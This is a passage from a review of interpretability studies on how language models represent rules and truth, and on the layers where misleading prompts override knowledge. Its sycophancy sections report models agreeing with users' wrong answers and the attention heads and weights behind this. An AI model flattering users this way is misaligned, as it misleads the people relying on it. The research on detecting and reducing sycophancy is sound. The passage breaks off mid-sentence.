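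Zhang and colleagues trained probes to identify repetition patterns such as ABBA, and their results suggest that large pretrained models represent these patterns in the middle layers. The result for Qwen3-8B broadly held in four other models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on only 120 sequences, so its success on new words is fairly strong evidence that the middle layers encode something about the pattern itself.

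Their control for word identity is less informative. The researchers interpret the lower accuracy on the last visible word as a shift from words to abstract structure. But the probes read the change each layer makes, so the lower accuracy shows only that the middle layers don't add the word again. The word may still be in the residual stream. The study also doesn't show where a model stores a false rule learned in training, because its patterns are all valid and come from examples in the prompt, a kind of rule the next section covers.

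### How a signal for truth can emerge

A model trained on both true and false statements may develop a signal for truth in general, as well as signals for particular facts. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this happens because false statements tend to appear together, so recognising one helps a model predict the next. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance.

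Researchers trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of a subject, its attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct and the sequence is true. Otherwise both are random and the sequence is false. If there are very many possible attributes, knowing whether a sequence is true reduces the average loss on the second attribute by the entropy of the split between true and false sequences. This reduction is 1 bit when half of the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. In the main experiment, with ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500.

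The model detects errors through cancellation. When it processes the second subject, attention combines the vectors for the first subject and its attribute. If the attribute is correct, the two vectors largely cancel, leaving a shorter state. Normalisation then rescales all states to the same length, which enlarges whatever remains in the shorter ones.

Suppose the signal for the second answer has length 1. The first pair cancels in a true sequence but leaves a remainder of length 2, at right angles to the signal, in a false one. The total length is then 1 in the true sequence and √5 ≈ 2.24 in the false one, so after normalisation the signal has length 1 and 0.45 respectively. The model is therefore more confident in the memorised answer after a true statement. In the trained model, probes could separate true from false sequences only after normalisation, so the result depends on where the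 probe is placed, even within one layer.

The location also varied between training runs. In models with more layers, some runs encoded truth at the first attribute and then copied it to the next subject, while others encoded it only at the next subject. The location found in one training run may therefore not be the same in another model trained on the same kind of data.

Ravfogel and colleagues found the same order of learning in small transformers trained on simple English facts. In Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model with 32 layers, linear classifiers separated true from false statements with more than 95 percent accuracy in all middle and late layers. The correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the average difference between the model's states for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise the probability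 of the correct ending, even after false sentences. This shows that this direction can affect the output, but not that Llama computes it by cancellation.

The mechanism would not automatically separate a correct rule from an equally common false one. In the toy model, a statement counts as true if it matches the answer the model saw most often for that subject. In Krestnikov's coherent condition, both rules produce answers equally often, so frequency does not distinguish them.

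### A proposed experiment

The experiment below could locate the two rules in models like Krestnikov's. It is a proposal and has no results yet. It uses the problem 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which the two rules solve as follows:

| | Correct rule | False rule |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: expand | 6x + 15 | 6x + 5 |
| Step 2: simplify | 2x + 15 | 2x + 5 |

Krestnikov's main models read and write one character at a time. The two solutions are identical up to "6x + " in step 1, then the correct one continues with "1" and the false one with "5". By step 2, the model only has to copy the number it wrote in step 1. The right place to measure is therefore the space just before the first differing character.

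**Before the first differing character.** Nothing in the text reveals which rule the solution will follow, and the model has seen both equally often. A probe for rule identity has nothing to find here, because the label would be a coin toss. But the state may contain the two candidate results, and the logit lens can search for both:

margin(l) = z_l("1") − z_l("5")

Here z_l is the lens's logit after layer l. If the model gives both rules equal probability, the margin ends near zero. Since a state that contains neither answer also gives a margin of zero, each answer needs its own score:

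score_l(d) = z_l(d) − average of z_l(d) over all problems

If both scores rise at the same layer, both answers become readable there, even if the margin stays at zero. Subtracting the average also removes any constant lens bias towards a digit. If a and c range from 2 to 9, 17 of the 64 products ac begin with 1, but c never does, so a constant bias towards "1" would inflate the correct rule's scores relative to the false rule's.

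Two linear probes per layer can test for the same results in forms that the lens can't decode. One predicts the first digit of ac and the other predicts c. The test set should contain only pairs of a and c that the probes weren't trained on, so that memorising the 64 combinations doesn't help.

The false rule's result, "5", needs extra controls because it is already in the prompt and the correct rule also uses it. One control is to check whether "5" scores higher than "3", which is also in the prompt but is not the result of either rule. A stronger control is a second model with the same starting weights and problems, but trained only on correct solutions. If "5" is just as easy to find in that model, finding it in the first one is not evidence of the false rule.

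It would help to repeat the experiment with a false rule as hard to compute as the correct one, such as a(b+c) = ab + (a+1)c. This gives 6x + 20, and the 20 is not in the prompt. The researcher should leave problems where both results begin with the same digit out of the analysis, and check that the model splits its probability about evenly between the two rules, since one of Krestnikov's consistent errors did worse than the truth.

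After the first differing character, the text contains either "6x + 1" or "6x + 5", so each solution has a definite rule label that a probe can learn to predict. High accuracy is not surprising, because comparing the text with the problem already reveals the rule. The model trained only on correct solutions is again a useful control. If a probe on its states does equally well on the same texts, the signal doesn't depend on having learned the false rule.

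A problem with a second bracket, such as 3(2x + 5) + 2(x + 4), makes the model use the rule again. The next number should be 8 after "6x + 15 + 2x + " and 4 after "6x + 5 + 2x + ". The model has to infer the rule from the first bracket and apply it to new numbers, so a rule signal at this position would help it predict the number. The training data would need many such problems that use the same rule for both brackets.

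Patching between problems with different numbers can then test whether the model uses that signal. Suppose a researcher copies a state from a false-rule solution of 4(3x + 7) + 5(x + 6) into the correct-rule solution of 3(2x + 5) + 2(x + 4), just before the last number. The output would normally be 8. It would change to 4 if the copied state carried the false rule, or to 6 if the state carried the other problem's answer or the number needed to produce it. If the output stays at 8, the copied state was not enough to change the rule.

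Chen and colleagues' one-layer model applied two rules that the probes could not distinguish, so the researcher should patch both the whole state and the change each layer makes to it, even at layers where probes fail.

The model must also be able to do the multiplication. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors never solved a multi-step arithmetic problem when they had to write the solution themselves. If a model can't calculate 3 × 5 in unseen problems, a missing "15" in the middle layers isn't evidence of where it keeps the correct rule. Repeating the training with different starting weights would then show whether the location is stable.

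## At which layers does a misleading prompt win over what the model knows?

A prompt can make a wrong answer compete with the right one even if the model never learned the wrong answer. The prompt may contain wrongly labelled examples, a false statement, an instruction not to say the answer, or a user's mistaken belief. In logit lens readings, its influence usually becomes visible about halfway through the network. Interventions give less uniform results. In Llama 3.1 8B, a user's false belief reaches the final position about five layers before it becomes visible in the logit lens, while in Qwen2.5 7B an instruction not to say a word has most of its effect in the last two layers.

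### Wrongly labelled examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found in *Overthinking the Truth* that models seem to go wrong in their later layers when a prompt misleads them. They gave each model a series of labelled examples, called demonstrations, followed by a new item to classify. Some prompts had only correct labels. In others, they permuted the labels consistently. In a task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals, for example, every plant might be labelled "sport", every sport "animal" and every animal "plant".

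The experiments used eight pretrained models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, plus instruction-tuned versions of three of them. The 14 datasets covered sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, logical inference and topic. GPT-J, which has 28 layers, was 28 points less accurate after 40 demonstrations with permuted labels than after 40 with correct labels. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the permuted label about twice as often as it did without demonstrations, so it was following the permuted labels and not just making more random errors. Random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points, and a mixture of half correct and half permuted labels lowered it by 12.

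The researchers then used the logit lens to measure accuracy at every layer. For tasks with two labels, they counted an answer as right if the correct label's probability was above its median across the dataset. This removes any constant bias the lens has towards one label.

Accuracy in the early layers was similar with correct and permuted demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues call the layers where the gap reaches half of its final size the critical layers. These were between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, at layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, at layers 13 to 17 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, and at layers 10 to 13 of 44 in the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX-20B. After that point, accuracy tended to keep rising with correct demonstrations. With permuted ones it tended to fall, so stopping early gave better answers. They call this decline overthinking.

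| Model | Stopped after layer | Permuted labels: full model | Permuted labels: stopped early | Correct labels: full model | Correct labels: stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Each of these averages has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain is clearly larger than the noise. But Llama-2-7B improved too, doing better on all 14 datasets when the researchers stopped it at layer 19.

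Even in GPT-J, the late layers cause less than half of the damage from permuted labels. At layer 16, a relative depth of 0.57, accuracy already differs by 16 points between the two kinds of demonstrations, out of a final gap of 28.

The middle layers draw on what the labels mean, so the model isn't simply learning a new code in which "positive" means negative. When the two sentiment labels were replaced with "A" and "B", middle-layer accuracy after incorrect demonstrations was no better than chance, whereas with the real words it was above chance. The effect also depends on wording. With permuted labels, accuracy rose and then fell in 10 of 15 prompt formats for the same sentiment task.

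### False induction heads

Stopping at layer 16 is the same calculation as reading layer 16 with the lens, so it doesn't show which later components lower accuracy. Halawi and colleagues therefore removed only the attention or only the MLPs from GPT-J's later layers. Removing late attention raised accuracy after permuted demonstrations from 37.4 to 47.6 percent, almost as much as early stopping did, while removing late MLPs raised it only to 38.0 percent.

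They suspected a variant of the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier case similar to the present one and copies what followed it. A false induction head would find earlier items of the same class and copy their wrong labels. To find such heads, they scored how each head divides its attention among the labels in the prompt:

score = attention to labels of same-class items − attention to labels of other items / (number of labels − 1)

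With three labels, a head that puts 0.5 of its attention on the labels of same-class items and 0.2 on the other labels scores 0.5 − 0.2/2 = 0.4. A head that attends equally to the labels of all three classes scores 0. In the models shown, scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

The researchers used only the toy task of plants, sports and animals to pick GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1 percent of the total. Setting these heads' outputs to zero closed an average of 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap on the 14 real datasets and lowered accuracy after correct demonstrations by 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap. The chosen heads raised the permuted label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while random heads did not raise either label's logit more than the other's.

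This is good causal evidence, because heads chosen on one task affected many others. Stopping GPT-J at layer 16 shrinks the gap by about 42 percent, so removing five heads has nearly as much effect as skipping all the later layers. Removing the heads has less effect in other conditions, closing 31 percent of the gap for random labels and 15 percent for half-correct ones. Some of the remaining gap could come from other heads that compensate for the removed ones.

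Belrose and colleagues later repeated the test with the tuned lens and found overthinking in other models, including BLOOM-560M. Most newer studies use other kinds of conflict, where the correct answer is not always ahead at first.

### A false statement against a remembered fact

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, replaced the demonstrations with a single false statement. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, favoured the false word on 96 percent of 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so on about 70 percent.

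In GPT-2's lens readings, the logits of the correct and false words both rise throughout the network, from below 1 to around 15. The false word's logit begins to exceed the correct word's after the fifth layer. This differs from overthinking because the correct word never has a clear lead that later layers reverse.

Two attention heads in the last two layers provide about 70 percent of the opposition to the false word. They attend to the false word itself and lower its logit rather than raise the correct word's. Multiplying these heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of correct answers from 4 to 50 percent. A similar change to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30 to 50 percent. The researchers chose the multiplier that gave the best result, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

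These heads can change the outcome, but their importance depends heavily on the prompts. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results after correcting the data. GPT-2 small had ranked the correct word first on only 5,179 of the original 10,000 prompts, even without the false statement. They also changed the second sentence to a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" This change alone raised the share of correct answers from 5 to 50 percent, about as much as changing the two heads. Much of the original effect therefore comes from the model repeating a sentence it has just seen.

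More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or electronics, where product names often contain the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Dotsinski and colleagues found that changing the two heads made GPT-2 choose the correct word more often than the false one in only three subject areas, including these two. They also found that such product names caused most of the early signal for the correct word that Ortu and colleagues had reported at the subject's position.

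The same approach worked poorly in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The lens showed almost nothing for either word in the first 15 layers, then a slow rise until layer 20. About half of each word's final logit appeared in the last layer. Both words gain from that jump, so it does little to explain the competition between them. Switching off the one head that strongly favoured the false word, or strengthening two that favoured the correct one, raised the share of correct answers only from 15 to 22 percent. Either more heads are involved in this model or the lens fails to identify the important ones.

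Linear probes find signs of a conflict earlier than the lens does. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B on questions paired with passages that either supported or contradicted its remembered answer. Probes on the last position could distinguish the two kinds of passage from about layer 8 onward, and reached about 90 percent accuracy at layer 14. A second set of probes, which predicted whether the model would follow the passage or its memory, performed best at layer 16.

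The researchers infer that the model first detects the conflict and then chooses a source, but two accuracy peaks only two layers apart are weak evidence for that order. The first probe may also detect something other than a conflict with memory. If researchers create a contradictory passage by swapping in a different name, the name may fit the rest of the passage badly, and the probe could detect that mismatch instead. All of this evidence comes from reading the model's state, not from changing it.

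*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) instead studies a conflict between facts in the model's own memory, with no misleading prompt. In lens readings, the entropy of a model with conflicting facts diverges from that of a clean model only at layer 40, with eight layers remaining.

### An instruction not to say a word

A prompt can also forbid the correct answer without suggesting another. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and added an instruction not to use that word. The more probable the word was without the instruction, the more often the model still produced it. The model produced the word in 5 percent of samples when that probability was below 0.2, and in 44 percent when it was at least 0.8.

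The model has 28 layers, which Rana numbers from 0 to 27. In lens readings, the forbidden word's probability stays near zero through layer 21, with or without the instruction, and then rises sharply. Among prompts where the word was already very likely without the instruction, its probability peaks around layer 25 and falls to 0.22 by the end when the model successfully avoids the word. When the model fails, the probability keeps rising, to 0.86. Without the instruction, both groups would have ended at about 0.93.

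The groups have to differ at the last layer, because Rana defines a failure by whether the model's top answer contains the word. The lens shows no difference before layer 22, which is more informative, but this could be due to a limitation of the lens, since it can't detect the word at all in earlier layers.

In a patching experiment, Rana ran the prompt with the instruction but replaced the state at the answer position with the state from a run without the instruction. Replacing the state after the last layer must undo the instruction completely, and in successes it raised the word's probability by 0.38. The increase was 0.24 one layer earlier and at most 0.07 at layers 24 and 25.

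In the successes, the last two layers can do most of the suppression on their own. When given a state at the answer position that shows no trace of the instruction, they still lower the word's probability almost as much as usual, so they must be using information about the instruction from other positions. This agrees with the lens, which shows the probability falling after layer 25.

In the failures, removing the instruction's effect from layers 20 to 27 instead lowered the forbidden word's probability, by up to 0.15. On average, naming the word in these prompts had made it more likely. This average overstates how often the instruction raises the probability, because the patching sample included similar numbers of prompts at every level of initial probability, while 70 percent of all failures were at the highest level. At that level, the instruction usually reduced the probability, but not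 by enough. The instruction raised the probability in 27 percent of all failures and 13 percent of successes.

Rana also compared how much the last layer's MLP and attention contribute to the forbidden word's logit. For the most probable words, the MLP raised the logit by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Rana measured these contributions in the normal run and did not test the MLP by patching it. Patching the attention output of one layer at a time changed the probability by no more than 0.10.

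Paying more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" doesn't explain the model's failures, because it happened in 93 percent of successes and 90 percent of failures. These results come from the second version of the paper, for which Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in the first, including applying the final normalisation twice at the last layer of the lens and letting earlier patches contaminate later ones.

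### A user's mistaken belief

Models often agree with a user who states a wrong answer, a behaviour known as sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) added sentences such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models of similar size agreed 63.7 percent of the time on average. Agreement rates were similar whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

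In Llama 3.1 8B, lens readings with and without the user's opinion begin to separate at layers 16 to 19. The correct answer takes the lead there when the prompt leaves the opinion out. When the opinion is included, the user's answer takes the lead and the correct answer never develops a strong one, which is another difference from overthinking. Wang and colleagues also describe a second stage, a deeper change in the model's representations, because the two runs' lens distributions differ most around layer 23. That peak could simply reflect growing confidence, since two distributions that favour different answers move further apart as each becomes more concentrated.

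The lens shows the layer at which the wrong answer becomes readable, but the user's opinion that causes it might arrive at an earlier layer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, separate the two with a control. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "(D) Helium". In one version of the prompt, the user says the answer is B, which is hydrogen, and the model agrees. In another, the user gives no opinion, but the letters for helium and hydrogen are swapped, so B is correct. The model's answer changes from D to B in both versions, but the user's opinion causes only the first change.

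The researchers took the last-position state from the original prompt and copied it into each version, one layer at a time. In the version with swapped letters, the patch had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model retrieves the letter of its answer, and then quickly restored D. In the version with the user's opinion, the patch began to restore D around layer 12. Information about the opinion had therefore reached the last position about five layers before the model retrieved an answer, although the lens couldn't yet detect it.

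In Llama, a small set of early attention heads carries information about the user's opinion. Removing these heads eliminated most of the model's agreement with the user and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the model answered in its own words, when the user objected after a correct first answer, and when the user described the wrong option without naming it. The heads therefore seem to carry the content of the opinion, not just a copied answer letter. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten were the same, and other heads appeared to suppress the model's first answer.

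Chen and colleagues selected questions on which the opinion changed a correct answer, so their results don't describe how the model resists a misleading opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion signal was spread over more attention heads.

Other studies find heads that affect sycophancy, but their roles differ. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) could decode changes from correct to incorrect answers from several parts of the model, but steering worked best in a few middle-layer heads. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) silenced a set of heads in Gemma-2-2B, and sycophancy rose from 28 to 81 percent while factual accuracy hardly changed, so those heads evidently reduce agreement. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads represent whether a statement is true, since Pandey found them by comparing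 correct opinions with incorrect ones.

### One matrix in ten of eleven models

Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, reports a much narrower location for sycophancy: a single MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The method changes the weights instead of the activations. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

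Each part of the chosen matrix responds to one input direction v and writes along one output direction u, with strength σ. When Noël weakened the strongest part, sycophancy fell by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening it raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. This increase strengthens the evidence that the part affects sycophancy, because the reduction alone might come from general damage to the models.

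Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, chooses the layer from the weights alone, before any behavioural test. This avoids the risk of trying every layer and reporting one that scored best by chance. Weakening the matrix can also affect other abilities. Weakening it too much produces irregular losses, but in Gemma-4-E2B-it a suitable change reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

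This is strong evidence that changing one matrix can control sycophancy, but not that the model resolves the conflict there. As with editing facts, the best place to change a behaviour need not be the place that produces it. A weight change acts at every token position and on every prompt, so it could reduce sycophancy by weakening the signal for the user's opinion, strengthening the remembered fact or making the model less agreeable in general.

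The findings about the matrix and the attention heads are compatible, because heads may bring the opinion to the last position while an MLP determines how strongly the model acts on it. Noël's method works on the ten other models in the set but fails on Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the behaviour is spread out. Chen and colleagues also found a more distributed signal in a Mistral model of the same version than in Llama 3.1 8B.

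Some directions can produce sycophancy but aren't necessary for it. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) added eight directions to neutral runs and reproduced 98 percent of the behavioural shift for one kind of sycophancy and 86 percent for another. Removing the same directions from sycophantic runs changed behaviour by less than 7 percent, so the model evidently has other ways to represent the same signal.

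### Why the depths differ

The table gives relative depths, counting each model's first layer as 1.

| Conflict | Model | From reading | From intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels | GPT-J | Accuracy curves part at 0.46–0.50 | Removing attention after 0.57 recovers much of the accuracy |
| False statement | GPT-2 small | False word pulls ahead from 0.50 | Two heads at 0.92 and 1.00 change many answers |
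| False statement | Llama 3.1 8B | Both words become readable from 0.50 | Heads at 0.88–1.00 have weak effects |
| Contradictory passage | Llama 3 8B | Probes peak at 0.44 for the conflict and 0.50 for the source used | Not tested |
| Forbidden word | Qwen2.5 7B | Successes and failures part from 0.82 | Most suppression in successes occurs at 0.96–1.00 |
| User's false belief | Llama 3.1 8B | Answers part at 0.50–0.59 | Opinion arrives from 0.41, answer from 0.56 |

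The Llama results show how much the readout matters, because the architecture is the same throughout. The lens detects a false statement and a user's opinion at about the same depth, although the tasks are different. It also starts to read the correct answer at that depth when nothing in the prompt is misleading. The depth at which two lens curves diverge is therefore largely the depth at which the lens can read any answer, and the curves would look the same if the conflict had started earlier. Probes and patching find signals several layers earlier.

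The patching results in the table are also limited, because they all come from the last position. If a patch in an early layer has no effect, the misleading information may already be present at the position of the false word or the user's opinion, and later layers can still retrieve it from there.

The late result for the forbidden word is harder to attribute to the readout, because patching supports it. The task may explain the delay, since a model can retrieve the wrong answer from the start when it follows a false label or a user's opinion, but may first let a forbidden word become likely and then suppress it. But the model is also different, and its answers become readable late even without the instruction. To separate the effect of the task from that of the model, researchers would have to patch the same model on both tasks.

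## Do models favour a wrong answer midway before giving the right one?

Even when nothing in the prompt is misleading, a model's middle layers sometimes seem to favour a wrong answer that later layers replace with the right one. A causal test on short, artificial tasks gives evidence of this in the larger Qwen2.5 models. In Llama-3-8B, the same test shows almost no such preference, although the logit lens shows a large one.

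### Pairs of prompts with opposite answers

The most direct study is *Wrong Before Right*, which Jiaqi Deng, an independent researcher, published in July 2026. It uses 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the answer. In 200 pairs a value changes, 48 involve an explicit negation, and 30 involve a permission. An invented example is "Visitors may enter" and "Visitors may not enter", each followed by a question to be answered "yes" or "no". At every layer, Deng uses the logit lens to find the margin of "yes" over "no" in each prompt, then subtracts one from the other:

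difference(l) = margin in the first prompt − margin in the second prompt

The subtraction cancels any bias that affects both prompts equally, including effects of their shared wording. Suppose the true margins are 1 and −1, but the lens adds 3 to every margin because "yes" is a common word. The lens then shows 4 and 2, and the difference is still 2.

Deng looks for layers where the difference has the opposite sign from its final value. The "wrong dip" is the furthest the difference gets from zero on that opposite side between relative depths of 0.25 and 0.90. For example, if the difference ends at +6 and its lowest value in that range is −0.8, the dip is 0.8. The study found these dips across 17 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, although the models' final answers were at least 97 percent accurate.

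A dip does not by itself show that the model has committed to wrong answers. If the two margins are 3.0 and 3.5, the difference is −0.5, but "yes" leads in both prompts, so the lens reading is right for the first and wrong for the second. Random variation can also produce a dip. If the lens can't yet detect either answer, the difference may fluctuate around zero and will probably be negative at some layer.

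A difference in the right direction can be equally misleading, because the model may still prefer the wrong answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 648 pairs of prompts, with and without a negation. Adding the negation moved the final margin toward the right answer in 95 to 98 percent of pairs. But on negated prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", the models preferred the right answer only 45 to 58 percent of the time.

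### A dip can come from the lens

Subtracting margins, like subtracting states, doesn't correct for a change of basis. In the two-token example from the section on the logit lens, the lens gives A a margin over B of 0 when the state means A and 2 when it means B, so the difference is −2. In the final output the margins are 1 and −1, so the difference is +2. The model distinguishes A from B correctly throughout, and the lens alone produces the negative difference.

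Deng tried to rule this out with the tuned lens, but the result depended on the text used to fit it. The dip shrank with a lens fitted on prompts like those in the study and returned with one fitted on general text. This is probably because the tuned lens tends to show the final answer too early, and the final answer is nearly always right on these prompts. A lens fitted on them can learn to turn any trace of "may not" into "no", even at a layer where the model hasn't yet done so. A lens fitted on general text has much less opportunity to learn this shortcut.

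That explanation is plausible, but the dip could also return because a lens fitted on general text corrects the basis error poorly for the directions that these unusual prompts use.

Deng's intervention provides better evidence. It used Patchscopes to copy middle-layer states into a neutral prompt, where the remaining layers could convert them into a readable form. In the Qwen2.5 models, the copied states could still push the output towards the wrong answer. This is hard to explain as information about the negation not having arrived yet, because the two states would then be nearly the same and the difference would be close to zero.

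In Llama-3-8B, the dip was 0.72 with the ordinary logit lens and only 0.023 with the transplant. The two measures may not be on the same scale, but they also rank models differently. On another set of prompts, Llama-3-8B had a larger dip than Qwen2.5-1.5B with the lens (0.72 compared with 0.49) but a smaller one with the transplant (0.05 compared with 0.13). Comparisons between model families based on the logit lens alone are therefore unreliable.

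### Instruction tuning and model family

Deng also used the transplant measure to compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions. A positive number in the table means the dip was larger in the instruction-tuned version.

| Model | Change in dip | Paired t |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
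| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |

The increase in Qwen2.5 from 3 billion parameters upwards is clear. The reversal in Llama-3-8B is much less certain, because a t of −2.31 is not very unusual among nine comparisons and Llama's dip was close to zero. Deng attributes the pattern to differences in how developers tune their models. Tuning may explain it, but the families also differ in pretraining and architecture, and each row compares only one pair of models.

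A fine-tuning experiment shows that models don't need to favour the wrong answer midway to reach the right one. When Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B only to give right answers, accuracy on held-out prompts rose from 96.5 to 100 percent, but the transplant dip grew from 0.13 to 0.36. When Deng also penalised lens margins that favoured the wrong answer in the middle layers, accuracy was again 100 percent, but the dip was 0.04. Two models can therefore answer these prompts equally well even though their middle layers differ greatly.

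### Do the last layers rescue the answer?

Deng argues that late layers correct the wrong preference, and tests this by scaling down everything the last 15 percent of layers add. If the argument is right, answers with large dips should change most often. One test used 200 pairs that reverse who does something to whom, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" (an invented example). In Qwen2.5-7B, weakening the last layers flipped 29.3 percent of the items with the largest dips and 3.4 percent of those with the smallest. Each group was a third of the items, so that is at most about 20 flips in one group and 2 in the other. On the original pairs the rates were 11.0 and 0 percent, and in Llama-3-8B they were 6.7 and 0 percent.

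Some of this gap is built into the test. When the last layers add nothing, the model's output equals the logit lens reading at a relative depth of 0.85, which is inside the range where Deng measures the dip. If the difference has the wrong sign at that depth, then by definition the item has a dip and its difference flips.

Compressing the late layers is a more independent test, because the layers still run. Deng replaced weight matrices in late MLPs with low-rank approximations, which keep only the strongest parts of each matrix. In small Qwen2.5 models, items with large dips were three to seven times more likely to flip. When the weights were instead rounded to fewer bits, the dip did not predict which items flipped, and the final margin was a better predictor. A large dip is therefore not just a sign that the final answer was close.

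Other results make it less clear that the late layers are special. The dip also predicted flips after pruning in the middle layers. For the pairs about who did what to whom, it predicted flips after low-rank compression of the middle layers as well. In Llama-3-8B, the transplant showed almost no wrong preference, yet the lens dip averaged 1.94 for items that flipped when late layers were removed and 0.62 for the others. The lens dip may partly measure how late an answer becomes readable.

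Most of the correction also seems to happen before the last layers. Removing the contribution of the last 15 percent of layers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the original pairs only from 98 to 95 percent. The last layer where the difference had the wrong sign was at a relative depth of 0.52 in the 7-billion-parameter base model and 0.55 to 0.59 in the 32-billion-parameter models.

The evidence comes from one researcher, Deng, mostly from single training runs and from two kinds of short prompt with one-token answers. In a first test on 96 longer scenarios, where the models wrote their answers freely, removing the late layers' contribution flipped 50 percent of the items with large dips and 36 percent of those with small ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When Deng scored the full answer phrases instead, the rates in Qwen2.5-7B were 48 and 0 percent. This difference is large,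 but it is less convincing because Deng changed the measure after a null result.

### When later layers make the answer worse

When a model answers a prompt correctly, any late change in its preference must be from wrong to right. Deng's models were right on nearly all the main pairs, so the study had little chance of finding late layers that turn a right answer into a wrong one, which can be seen only when the final answer is wrong.

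Zhou and colleagues found such harm on their negated prompts. They let each position attend only to itself and the first token from a chosen layer onwards, so attention could no longer bring in other information. The share of right answers rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent in Mistral-7B. These figures are for the best starting layer, which was always in the second half of the network. Selecting the best result makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new prompts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that late attention heads promote words associated with the negated concept, such as "bird" after "cannot fly". This resembles the late harm that Halawi and colleagues found after wrongly labelled examples.

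Counting letters may be another case, though the evidence is weaker. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. Accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. At the word's last token, probes recovered the right count more than 80 percent of the time in most layers, but did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. In lens readings, the wrong answer's lead over the right one grew in the last layers of Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA-3.2-3B.

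Datta and colleagues interpret this as suppression of the right count. However, the lens analysis includes only prompts that the model got wrong, and it compares the right count with the model's final answer. The gap between the two would widen late in any model that becomes confident late, even if the right count had never been ahead.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can also handle a negation without first settling on the answer it has to reject. When Gemma 3 12B correctly answers a question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads and MLP neurons promote an alternative such as "Paris". Subtracting the average effect of negation from the state at the last prompt position, around layer 25, restored the original answer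 in up to 48.6 percent of cases. Models often fail to adjust for the negation. Across eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, the answer stayed the same in 37 to 71 percent of cases.

This differs from the forbidden words that Rana studied, which became likely in late layers before the model suppressed them. Models may therefore use different mechanisms to process an instruction not to say a word and a question that contains "not", although the two studies used different models.

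### Intuitive wrong answers

People asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before Springfield. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested whether language models show a similar sequence across layers. They applied the logit lens to 18 base models of 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois or "fish" for the type of animal a whale is. Others had a wrong answer that was not tempting, such as Marseilles for the capital of France.

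From the margin of the right answer over the wrong one at each layer, the researchers measured a change of mind as follows:
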